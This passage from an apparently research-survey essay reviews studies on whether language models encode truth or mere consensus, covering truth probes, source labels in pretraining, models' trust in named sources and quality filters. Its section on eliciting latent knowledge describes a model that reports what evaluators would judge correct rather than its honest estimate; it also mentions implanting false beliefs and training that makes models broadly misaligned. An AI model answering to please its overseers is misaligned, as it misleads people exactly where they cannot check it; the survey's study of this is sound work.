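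The researchers then test the probe on sentences it hasn't seen. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random true sentence scores higher than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value near 0 means the probe almost always scores false sentences higher than true ones.

Collin Burns and colleagues drew attention to the idea in 2022 with a method that needs no labels. It gives the model each question twice, once with the answer yes and once with the answer no, and looks for a direction whose two probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, minimise

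(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises probabilities near 0.5. The formula doesn't identify which end of the direction is "true". Agreement rates between independent sources leave the same ambiguity.

A year later, in *The Geometry of Truth*, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used simple statements labelled true or false to find directions in a model's activations that separate the two. Directions found on one topic also separated true from false statements on another, and shifting the activations along them could make the model treat false statements as true.

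### How far truth directions carry over

Negation caused the first serious trouble. Probes trained on plain statements often failed on the same facts with "not" in them. In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained this by splitting the direction in two. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. Then the activations are roughly

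a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where t_G is a general truth direction and t_P is a direction that reverses under negation. Among plain statements, true and false ones differ along t_G + t_P, so a probe trained on them points that way. Among negated statements they differ along t_G − t_P. The probe therefore separates negated statements by an amount proportional to

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

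If t_P is longer than t_G, this is negative and the probe ranks negated statements backwards.

Poulis and colleagues found this reversal in layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, where a probe with near-perfect scores on plain statements had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones. In those layers, the probe mostly detects whether the city and the country belong together. By the middle layers, t_G dominates and the same kind of probe works well on negated statements.

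Probes trained on simple facts still failed on harder statements, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" when the list had five cities. Arithmetic probes failed on sums with several steps. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact turned the direction by almost 90 degrees. These models had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that how well a probe generalises depends more on the model than on the probe.

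In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth, including definitions, facts about the world and facts within fiction, working mainly with the larger Llama 3.3 70B. Each probe worked well on the other kinds, but scored only about 0.55 when the model had changed its answer to please a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them, so the model did have a general direction. The individual probes had found mixtures of general and specific directions.

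However, the general direction did poorly on the third condition. Pushing the model along directions specific to one kind of truth made it more confident in correct answers, but pushing it along the general direction made it slightly worse. A direction can be readable from a network without having much effect on its answers.

"Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" counts as true in these tests, although Frodo is fictional. A probe that scores it as true is responding to agreement with the accepted text on a subject, which for most of geography is also true.

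### What a model represents and what it answers

In *Represented but misread*, Jochen Laubrock compared probes with models' own answers in six base models and their post-trained versions. The "answer" is how much more likely the model was to output "True" than "False". One task was to judge negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". The table converts his sensitivity scores into the share of true–false pairs that each method ranked correctly, so 50% is chance.

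| Model | Probe, base model | Answer, base model | Answer, post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 71% | 99% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 100% | 27% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 52% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The base version of Apertus contained the information needed to judge every statement correctly, but its answers tended to rank the statements backwards. Post-training repaired this. (The two Gemma base models seldom used either answer word, so their figures are less certain.)

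Laubrock trained a second probe on plain statements and applied it to negated ones. It ordered only 18% of pairs correctly in the OLMo 2 base model and 16% in Apertus. This suggests that the earlier failure arose because the direction registered whether a city and a country belong together, as in the early layers that Poulis and colleagues studied. After the first stage of post-training, the figures rose to 69% for OLMo 2 and 98% for Apertus.

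Laubrock also copied activations from the post-trained models into the base models. From about the middle of the network onward, Laubrock only needed to copy the activations at positions after the statement to repair the answers. In OLMo 2, the representation of the statement itself had also changed in the layers just before the middle.

The gap between what a model represents and how it answers was much smaller for assorted plain facts. OLMo 2's base model ordered 90% of pairs correctly in its answers, and the probe ordered 94% correctly. The probe could recover facts that the model represented but had failed to combine with "not", though it couldn't supply facts the model lacked.

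In another task, Laubrock asked the models whether German texts came from a human or an AI, which tests whether a network represents a text's source. Probes ordered 83% of pairs correctly for short chat messages, 97% for newspaper articles and over 99% for textbook summaries. Simple word counts did at least as well, so the clues lay in ordinary style. The models' own answers were often near chance or worse, and post-training lowered their accuracy in 14 of 18 comparisons.

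The difference may come from the examples used in post-training. OLMo 2's examples included 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true, but Laubrock found none that asked whether a human or an AI had written a text. He therefore trained the OLMo 2 base model on ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 news articles with correct authorship labels. In its answers, the trained model ordered about 94% of pairs correctly for newspaper articles and 84% for textbook summaries, but only 34% for chat messages. The features that distinguish AI from human writing in the news partly reverse in chats. A few thousand labels can connect a model's answers to information it already represents, but those answers may be wrong for a different kind of text.

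### The objection from eliciting latent knowledge

Even a probe that passed all these tests might report what most writers would say. Paul Christiano and colleagues raised a general form of this worry in a 2021 report on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report the information it holds when people can't check the answer. According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), they contrasted a direct translator, which reports what the model represents, with a human simulator, which reports what a human judge would conclude from the available evidence.

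Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the worry into a theorem. One of their examples is an AI that answers questions about the weather from a station's readings. During training, developers reward answers that they can check, and their checks are always right. The argument then runs as follows:

1. One possible system gives its honest best estimate. Another gives whatever answer the evaluators would judge correct.
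2. While the evaluators are right, both systems give the same answers and earn the same rewards.
3. A training method that depends only on behaviour therefore has no reason to prefer the honest one.
4. The two can diverge later, on questions where the evaluators would be mistaken.

The theorem concerns feedback on behaviour, so it does not strictly apply to a probe, which uses activations. But the probe's labels raise the same problem. People label the statements they are sure about, and on those statements "true" and "what informed people say" have the same labels, so a probe fitted to them could have found either.

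Methods without labels don't avoid the problem, because negating a statement also reverses whether most people believe it. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) lists features that a probe might detect instead of truth, including how common a belief is.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a case close to slant in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They used statements from PolitiFact, a fact-checking website, each with a label for accuracy and an unrelated label for political leaning. Most of the methods they tried on Llama 3.1 8B found the political leaning, even when the prompt was about accuracy. Such methods tend to find the most prominent difference in the activations, which in political text may be the speaker's side.

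### A test that separates truth from consensus

To tell the two apart, one needs statements on which they disagree:

| Statement | True? | Widely believed? | Score if the probe tracks truth | Score if it tracks common belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | High | High |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No | Low | Low |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | No | Often | Low | High |
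| Bulls charge a cape whatever its colour | Yes | Less often | High | Low |

A fair test would be to train the probe only on statements like the top two, freeze it, and then apply it to statements like the bottom two. Training on misconceptions would spoil the test because, if the correct answer is always the unpopular one, the probe can separate the answers perfectly by finding a direction for popularity and marking the less popular answer as correct.

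The test must also distinguish what people believe from what the corpus states. Many people may think Sydney is Australia's capital, but encyclopedias and government pages give Canberra, so a probe could pass by tracking well-edited text. A stricter test would use claims that most of the corpus gets wrong and that later evidence settled, which is possible with models trained only on old text. Before 1913, for example, most geologists who wrote about the continents held that they had stayed in place. One could fit a probe to plain facts in a model trained only on text from before that year, then check whether the probe scores continental drift above fixed continents. Failure would prove little, since the old text may not contain enough evidence for drift.

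Several studies have come near this design, but none of the following ran the strict version.

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite misconceptions. The probes scored 0.80 to 0.97 across 11 models. In the four models where the paper compares methods directly, asking the model how likely its answer was to be true scored only 0.44 to 0.64. Misconceptions can therefore be distinguished from correct answers much better using the activations than using the models' stated confidence. But these probes were trained on labelled misconceptions, so they may have learned to recognise an unpopular answer. On ordinary questions, the same probes scored 0.39 to 0.66. Training on several datasets together raised this to 0.73 to 0.91 in the larger models.

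*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) came closer by using falsehoods that people once believed. For Darwin, one was that the luminiferous aether carries light. The researchers compared these with false statements on the same topics that people of the time would have rejected. The direction separating the two groups was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction (cosine −0.003), and they concluded that endorsement by an era is distinct from truth.

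That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine explains only 56% of the variation in how well a probe for one kind of truth works on another, while a version that gives more weight to the directions in which activations vary more explains 98%. Modern authors also write that there is no aether. Both groups of statements are false by today's consensus, so the study separates truth from the consensus of 1882 but not from the consensus of the corpus. Sturgeon and colleagues themselves warn that their probes may track how likely a statement is to appear.

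Their other experiments suggest that the internal signal moves when training changes what a model accepts. Training Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in a historical character's voice made it talk like the character, but the scores for the character's false beliefs moved only 5% of the way from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. After training that made a model broadly misaligned, the scores for statements that denied or praised historical atrocities moved 28% of the way.

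*Social Priors* (2026) gives the clearest result. The experimenters fitted one truth direction on an unmodified Qwen3-32B, froze it, and applied it to versions of the model that had learned to accept one of four rival accounts and reject the other three. The direction still worked almost perfectly on ordinary statements. In all 12 cases that allowed the check, negating claims from the account a model accepted lowered their scores, and negating claims it rejected raised them.

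So the same direction marked incompatible accounts as true, depending on which one a model had learned. We would expect this if the direction tracks what a model has learned to accept, like the truth bit in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*.

A probe for accepted claims is still useful, because it can reveal when a model asserts something it doesn't accept. Most lie-detection studies have this aim. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), for example, discards every question that the model normally gets wrong, because it tests whether probes can recover a model's usual answer while the model plays a character. This makes sense for detecting lies, but it removes the questions needed to distinguish truth from a shared mistake.

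### Shared features across languages

The evidence for one representation across languages is stronger. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "The opposite of small is" in English, French and Chinese. They broke its activations into features, patterns that each correspond roughly to one concept. The same features for smallness, opposites and largeness were active in all three languages, while separate features determined the language of the answer.

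When the researchers then replaced the feature for opposites with one for synonyms, the model gave a word for "small" in each language. This meets two of the conditions for a common representation, since the model uses the same feature across languages and changing that feature changes its answers. The larger of two models they compared also had more than twice the proportion of features shared between languages.

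A model's answers can still differ between languages, as they do when people ask commercial models about Chinese politics in Chinese and in English. In *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025), Mingyang Wang and colleagues found one reason. The models they studied represented facts in a form common to several languages through most layers and converted them into a particular language near the end. This conversion sometimes failed, so a model that represented the right answer could give it in one language and give a wrong one in another.

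Shared concepts probably don't fully explain a model's political answers, since sources can share concepts and still disagree about them. A model can have the same concepts of the Communist Party and democracy in every language but connect them differently depending on the language of the question, because a question in Chinese makes Chinese authors more likely in p(s | prompt). The tracing experiment didn't test this, because it concerned opposites, about which French and Chinese authors agree.

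### Do different models converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues make the bolder claim that networks trained on different data, even on images and on text, are converging on one statistical model of reality. To test this, they use captioned pictures. They list a picture's nearest neighbours according to a vision model and its caption's nearest neighbours according to a language model, then count how many items appear on both lists. Better language models agreed more with vision models.

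A camera doesn't have a newspaper's slant, so agreement between a language model and a vision model is better evidence of a common world than agreement between two language models trained on the same web text. But Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap reached only about 0.16, where 1 is perfect. The pictures and captions also come from people, who choose what to photograph and upload.

Later work supports a narrower claim. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha and colleagues translated one text model's representations into another's without any matched examples, which would be impossible if the two had nothing in common. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed that larger networks can score as more similar merely because of their size. Correcting for size removed much of the apparent overall convergence,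 but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained.

Convergence between two language models is weak evidence of truth. Training pushes each model to match its corpus, and the corpora overlap heavily, even in their political stances. Models with the same predictions should also share internal patterns, according to Marconato and colleagues' theorem. The models would converge in this way even if every document in the corpus repeated the same mistake.

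In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. So agreement among five assistants is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent sources.

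### Internal maps and their failures

A common world model should be easiest to find in geography, because a city's latitude is a fixed fact that few authors have a reason to misstate. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes on Llama 2's activations for place names and recovered the places' positions on the globe. The best probes accounted for about nine tenths of the variation in the coordinates. Other probes recovered the dates of historical figures, artworks and news headlines.

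A model can learn such a layout even if no page in the corpus contains a map. Mitchell points out that even simple statistics about which words occur together can produce one. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, by Karkada and colleagues (2026), explains why. If how often two place names appear together depends mainly on the distance between the places, a model that learns those frequencies will also arrange the names by position. The layout reflects the world because thousands of authors mention neighbouring towns together, whatever their opinions, so it is an example of a common component that survives differences between sources.

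But a network may not use the map that researchers can read from it. Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) by training networks on turn-by-turn taxi directions through New York. The networks gave valid routes almost every time, but they often failed a test of consistency. A network with a coherent map should allow the same next turns after two routes that end at the same junction, and it should distinguish between routes that end at different junctions. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the networks' predictions contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist.

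The incoherence caused failures when routes included detours. With detours on just 1% of turns, one network's success rate fell from nearly 100% to about two thirds. It had learned enough to continue typical routes, but it had not learned a single map that accounted for every route.

Vafa and colleagues extended the idea to physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a network on planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' paths accurately. But when the researchers trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, the predicted forces didn't follow Newton's law of gravity, and the law they implied changed from one sample of solar systems to another. On Andreas's scale, the network could do some of what an orrery does without containing a simulator.

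In the taxi experiments, networks trained on random journeys recovered the streets better than networks trained on efficient routes, because random journeys include turns that efficient routes leave out. A corpus in which every author avoids the same subject has a similar gap, and a model can predict those authors very well without learning about that subject.

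## Labelling sources in training, and the weight models give to sources

A web crawler saves the address of every page it collects, but developers usually discard the address and train on the text alone. The model then has to infer from the wording who is writing. In source conditioning, the developer puts each document's origin in front of its text during training, so the model doesn't have to infer it.

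### Why a label might help

When a document x comes with a source label s, the penalty for it becomes −log p̂(x | s). In the earlier example, source A affirms a claim 90% of the time and source B 20%. A model that can't tell the sources apart does best by affirming the claim 69% of the time. With labels, it can learn to affirm the claim 90% of the time after A's name and 20% after B's.

Once a model has learned from the label that source A favours a claim, it expects more articles from A to support that claim, so training on another one should change little else in the network. Without the label, the same article would raise the probability the model gives the claim wherever the context looked similar. The label therefore lets the model attribute the slant to A and keep it out of its general expectations about the subject.

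Labelling sources doesn't make the model's default neutral. If a user asks a question with no label, the prediction with the lowest loss is still the weighted mix of sources, which is 69%. A developer could give A and B equal weight and get 55%, but the labels are not a reason to choose those weights.

Labels also don't show which source is right. The labelled corpus would look the same whether the claim was true and A accurate or the claim was false and B accurate. An address identifies a website, which may not be the real author. If forty news sites print one ministry's script, the copies have forty different addresses but the same author.

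### Web addresses in front of documents

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the website's name before each document for the first 90% of training. They didn't penalise the model for failing to predict the name. For the last 10% they removed the names so the model would also work without them. This stage was necessary because a model that saw names throughout training averaged only 50.3 on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning when the names were missing, compared with 55.7 for a model trained without names and 56.7 for one trained in two stages.

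In the main comparison, the models had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens. The labelled model scored 56.7. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so the labels reduced the data needed by a third. The method also helped at sizes from 600 million to 8 billion parameters and with three different web corpora. But the labels raised the score by only one point, and the team trained each model once. The labelled model was no better at predicting ordinary text.

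Replacing each website's name with a random string again gave an average of 56.7. A random string contains no hint that the source is an encyclopedia or a joke forum, so the benefit seems to come from knowing which documents belong together. Short topic descriptions written by another model worked almost as well (56.6), while web address endings such as "org", which group far too many sites together, did worse (56.2).

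Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritise documents from useful groups, or may better organise what it learns. Only the first would be a step towards judging sources, and their tests don't distinguish between the two.

Users could also steer the model with the names. On a common-sense test with no worked examples, it scored 54.7% without a web address in the prompt, 60.9% after the address of the trivia site Fact Monster, and 53.6% after that of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. The model had learned the same facts in each case, but the address changed which authors it imitated.

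Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) confirmed part of this in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on educational web pages. For the labelled model, they attached full web addresses to the pages, leaving 10% unlabelled throughout training. This model matched an ordinary model trained on 100 billion tokens after only 60 billion. But it did better only when each test question came after five worked examples (47.8 against 46.7). Without examples, the scores were 46.9 and 46.7. Labels for quality or topic didn't speed up training, although topic labels were good for steering the model's output.

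They couldn't reproduce the gain from the two-stage method, possibly because they used different data and tests. A full web address identifies the source, but its ending often summarises the page as well.

A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that quality scores could speed up training as much as web addresses, provided the scores were finely graded. Giving the model both brought no lasting extra benefit. This fits the idea that labels work by sorting documents into small groups.

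At least one large model already uses the method. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes training texts that begin with a readable line giving the content type, language, subject area and source. None of the experiments with addresses measured political slant, so it is still untested whether labels keep a source's slant out of a model's default answers.

### When labels make a model worse

In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied labels using artificial languages, so they knew exactly how each string was generated. Five binary choices between rules determined each string's grammar, giving 32 possible grammars. Half the training strings had a label revealing some of these choices, and the other half had none.

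The researchers then gave each model the beginning of a new string, with no label, and checked whether its continuation was grammatical.

| Choices revealed by the label | First 5 symbols given | First 10 | First 25 | First 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Detailed labels made the models almost useless with very short prompts, but did little or no harm with longer ones. Probes on the networks' activations suggest that the short prompts failed because a model trained with detailed labels could barely identify the grammar after five symbols, whereas one trained without labels could. In the mixture formula, the label had supplied s during training, so the model had learned less about estimating p(s | prompt) from a few symbols. The average prediction loss without labels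 was about the same for all the models, so it did not reveal the problem.

Most questions to a chatbot are short and come without a web address. If real text behaves the same way, a model trained with labels could be worse at working out what kind of author a question calls for. That would also explain why Fan and colleagues saw gains only with longer prompts. However, real web addresses may be closer to the mild labels in the second row, and the strings used here make no claims that could be true or false.

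### Learning which source to believe

A label would be more useful if a model learned that one source tends to be right and then accepted that source's new claims more readily. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) showed that models can do this.

Researchers gave famous people random aliases and trained an existing 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about them. The training text also included definitions of the aliases, such as a statement that "xyz" stands for Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the questions and answers, and definitions with the second always contradicted them.

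In a second round, the model saw only new definitions, some with the reliable tag and some with the other. It later answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag, although nothing in the second round rewarded it for treating the tags differently. The effect was small but held up over 20 runs, and it was stronger in larger models.

When the researchers asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did better with a tag it had never seen than with the reliable one. They couldn't explain this. The model may have learned to discount the unreliable tag more than to trust the reliable one.

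As with the invented newspapers in *Formality is Favored*, "reliable" here means only that a source agreed with other training text.

When Slocum and colleagues implanted false beliefs, it made little difference which institutions the documents credited. This is compatible with the earlier result, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues used a whole round of training to teach the model what the tags meant, while Slocum and colleagues relied on whatever reputations a model had already picked up. So a model can learn to give a source's claims more weight, but there is little evidence that ordinary pretraining teaches it to do this for real institutions.

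### Recognising a source and preferring it

Researchers can test trust more directly by naming sources in the prompt of a trained model. The results are easy to misread if one confuses recognising a source, preferring it, and estimating its reliability accurately. A model recognises a source if it treats the source's different names as belonging to the same organisation. It prefers a source if it chooses that source's material over equally good material from elsewhere. Its reliability estimate is accurate if it matches the source's record on checked claims.

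*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested the first two in 12 models. Recognition was good but uneven. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its usual name, but only 53% under its handle on the social network X. An impostor could exploit such gaps by inventing a name that resembles the usual name more closely than the real handle does.

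The researchers measured models' preferences by showing them pairs of stories with the same meaning under different outlets' names. The larger models had strong preferences and largely agreed with one another.

They then used real coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that collects a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article on each event. The models had to choose one of the three. Hiding or swapping the outlets' names changed the choices substantially, and articles written from a right-wing perspective were chosen more often when they carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Some of the models' apparent political preference for certain articles is therefore a preference for certain outlets. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect, and sometimes strengthened their preference for left-leaning and centrist articles.

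The models' preferences among sources can be sensible, as when they chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medical papers but 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. Preferences can also have nothing to do with accuracy. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements, each under ten descriptions of the author, for 192,000 ratings in all. With no author given, average agreement was above 90%. Attributing the same statements to "a person from China" lowered the ratings in all four models. The drop was largest in the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, at about 6 points overall and 24 points on international politics.

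In one case, DeepSeek Reasoner rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when its author was described as "a person" and 0% when the author was described as a person from China. It explained that a Chinese author should follow Beijing's position. The model used the label to decide what such an author ought to say, which doesn't help decide whether the statement is right.

### Knowing which source is reliable, and acting on it

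*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) tested the media literacy of language models with documents written in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to 4chan. The documents described invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, so the models couldn't already know the answers. Every document came with an address, and the prompt told the models to ignore untrustworthy sources.

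The table shows how often models went wrong when the poor source was 4chan. In the first task, only the 4chan page contained an answer, and the model should have declined to give one. In the other tasks, the model also had a page from *Britannica*, the *New York Times* or Wikipedia, and the ranges cover the results for all three.

| Model | Repeated the answer from 4chan | Failed to give the reliable source's answer | Used 4chan's information in a summary |
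|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 18–24% | 46–50% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 10–13% | 20–31% |
| o4-mini | 96% | 1–4% | 24–30% |
| o3 | 99% | 1–3% | 41–54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37% | 3–7% | 5–11% |

When sources conflicted directly, OpenAI's o3 nearly always chose the better one, yet it almost always repeated 4chan's claim when nothing contradicted it. All the models could identify the more trustworthy sources when asked, so ignorance can't explain this. In a test with real news articles, Gemini rated Reuters as more reliable than an unknown site but refused to choose between their conflicting accounts. Models that reasoned before answering generally did better. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

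Ahdritz and Kleiman think part of the cause is that models learn from unlabelled text, and suggest source conditioning as a remedy. It might help, but the experiment with random strings is a reason for caution, because its labels improved test scores without carrying any information about quality.

Sources that differ less than *Britannica* and 4chan are harder to tell apart. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as a country's teacher-to-pupil ratio in a given year. They then told the model that a named news site had given a figure, and asked again. The figure was the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. The 132 sites varied independently in popularity and reliability.

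Over nearly 670,000 trials, the models moved only slightly further towards a figure when it came from a more reliable site, though a sensible reader would give reliability more weight. They gave popularity about twice as much weight as reliability, but gave little weight to either. Newer and larger models were better at moving towards figures that improved on their first answer, but no better at favouring reliable sites. Some simple instructions helped, such as asking a model to rate the site's reliability before answering.

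*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) points out that this design can show whether a model estimates sources' reliability poorly or fails to use good estimates. A model with poor estimates needs better information about sources, while one that doesn't use good estimates needs different training.

The standard for rating news sites is also open to dispute. Ashkinaze and colleagues used a score that other researchers had built from several existing ratings, which mostly agreed with each other. But *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), which compares models' trust in outlets with one such set of ratings, warns that the ratings are contested and centred on the English-speaking world. A single score per outlet also hides differences in accuracy between topics.

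### The appearance of sound method

A source can also gain influence through the way it presents a claim. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace discussion in which four sources estimated, say, the share of customers a company keeps. One source disagreed with the rest. The researchers measured the model's reliance on that source as

(model's estimate − average of the others) / (dissenter's figure − average of the others)

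If the others say 82% and the dissenter says 49%, an estimate of 60% gives a reliance of 0.67.

In some versions the dissenter described a plausible method and gave valid statistics. In others the method was the same but the statistics were impossible, such as a margin of error far too narrow for a survey of 2,400 customers. Adding impossible statistics increased reliance about 74% as much as adding valid ones. Technical jargon that didn't suit the task had little effect, so scientific language alone doesn't explain the increase.

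When asked to review the claim on its own, the models identified the narrow margin as a flaw at least 95% of the time. In the discussion, the five models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned the margin in only 12% to 29% of cases, and often relied on the source anyway. The other impossible statistics were harder to spot, and the models usually missed one of them even when reviewing it on its own.

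Pradhan and Goley also tried a checklist of the exact flaws to look for. The table shows how much the models relied on the dissenter when nobody else agreed with it.

| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics | Impossible, with checklist | Valid, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
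| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

They conclude that the checklist produced blanket scepticism, because Opus and Sonnet also came to distrust valid statistics. That conclusion is a little harsh, because the gap between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models, and GPT-5.4 lost very little trust in the valid ones. But the checklist works only for someone who already knows which flaws to expect.

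### When a favoured source has the worse item

Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, measured how much source preference harms users. They had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and research papers and select items for a user. A separate model, which couldn't see the sources, judged which of the user's requirements each item met. The researchers compared items that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the results.

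Every model favoured some sites and avoided others. Ten of the 12 preferred Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia. The researchers also compared pairs of items in which one met one fewer requirement than the other, counting only the cases where a model selected just one of the two. Models chose the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a favoured site and the better one came from an avoided site, 19% of the time when both sites were neutral, and 2% of the time when the better item came from the favoured site and the worse one from the avoided site.

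A favoured site might offer real advantages that the judge couldn't see, such as easier refunds. But in a further test, the researchers swapped the site names on pairs of items and left the descriptions unchanged. In shopping, a favoured name raised an item's selection rate by 19 to 65 percentage points, depending on the model.

Some of this preference arose because models tended to assume that a favoured retailer was cheap when a listing gave no price. Adding the same price to both products reduced the preference by 3 to 28 points. Telling the models that the retailer's address had nothing to do with the price had almost no effect, much like the request for impartiality in the news experiment. Telling them that the avoided retailer was usually cheap worked, but only by replacing one assumption about price with another.

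The preferences may come partly from post-training. Khan and colleagues found that how often an outlet's name appeared near the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten training corpora didn't explain its ranking, and that two models with the same base could have quite different preferences. Song and colleagues showed one way post-training could create a preference. They invented retailers and trained three models on 5,000 pairs of products, always rewarding the choice of the better product. When one retailer had the better product in 80% of the pairs, the models later chose it 70% to 75% of the time between equally good products. When it had the better product in half the pairs, they showed no preference.

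The same balancing removed an existing preference for Amazon. Applying it to news would also remove a preference an outlet had earned through accuracy. To keep earned preferences and remove the rest, a developer would need training examples in which each outlet is right as often as it is in reality, and that requires checking the outlet's claims against anchors.

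## Filtering and reweighting the corpus

Instead of teaching a model which sources to trust, a developer can change how much it reads from each one. If a filter keeps a share k_s of the text from source s, that source's weight in the corpus becomes

π′_s = π_s k_s / Σ_t π_t k_t

In the earlier example, source A supplied 70% of the text about a claim and affirmed it 90% of the time, while source B supplied 30% and affirmed it 20% of the time. A filter that keeps 10% of A's pages and 30% of B's leaves seven pages from A for every nine from B. The rate at which the model affirms the claim by default then falls from 69% to 51%, even though the filter edits no pages. Whether this is an improvement depends on which source is more accurate, which most filters don't test for.

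### Quality filters

The most common filter is a classifier that scores pages for quality. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The developer collects a small set of trusted documents, such as encyclopedia articles, and a large sample of ordinary web pages. A program turns each document into a list of numbers, and the classifier learns to tell the two groups apart. It then scores every page in the crawl, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring pages, say, the top 10%.

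If p_H(x) is the probability of document x among the trusted documents and p_W(x) its probability on the ordinary web, an ideal classifier gives it the score

s(x) = p_H(x) / ( p_H(x) + p_W(x) )

A page can score well partly because the web contains little like it. Suppose page X is equally probable among the trusted documents and on the web, so it scores 0.5. Page Y is a quarter as probable as X among the trusted documents but a fortieth as probable as X on the web, so it scores 0.91.

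Nait Saada and colleagues found that strict filtering made their models better at standard tests but, with several of the trusted sets, worse at predicting the trusted documents themselves. Training on clean text should also help a model with messier text, but training on the high-scoring pages did not. The researchers conclude that the filter's scores mostly reflect style and subject matter.

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) tested whether quality scores track factual accuracy, using a rebuilt version of the filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3, with Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit as the trusted set. It compared the scores of 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual accuracy with those of 7,700 articles from outlets rated low, and found no significant difference. The ratings apply to whole outlets, so some articles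 in the second group were surely accurate, but a filter that protected a model from unreliable news should still have separated the two groups at least a little.

Gururangan and colleagues collected 910,000 articles from US high school newspapers and found that the filter gave higher scores to those from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas. Each effect was small. Articles from an area with 17 percentage points more graduates scored one point higher on average, and all the characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject mattered more. An opinion piece about Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than one about food.

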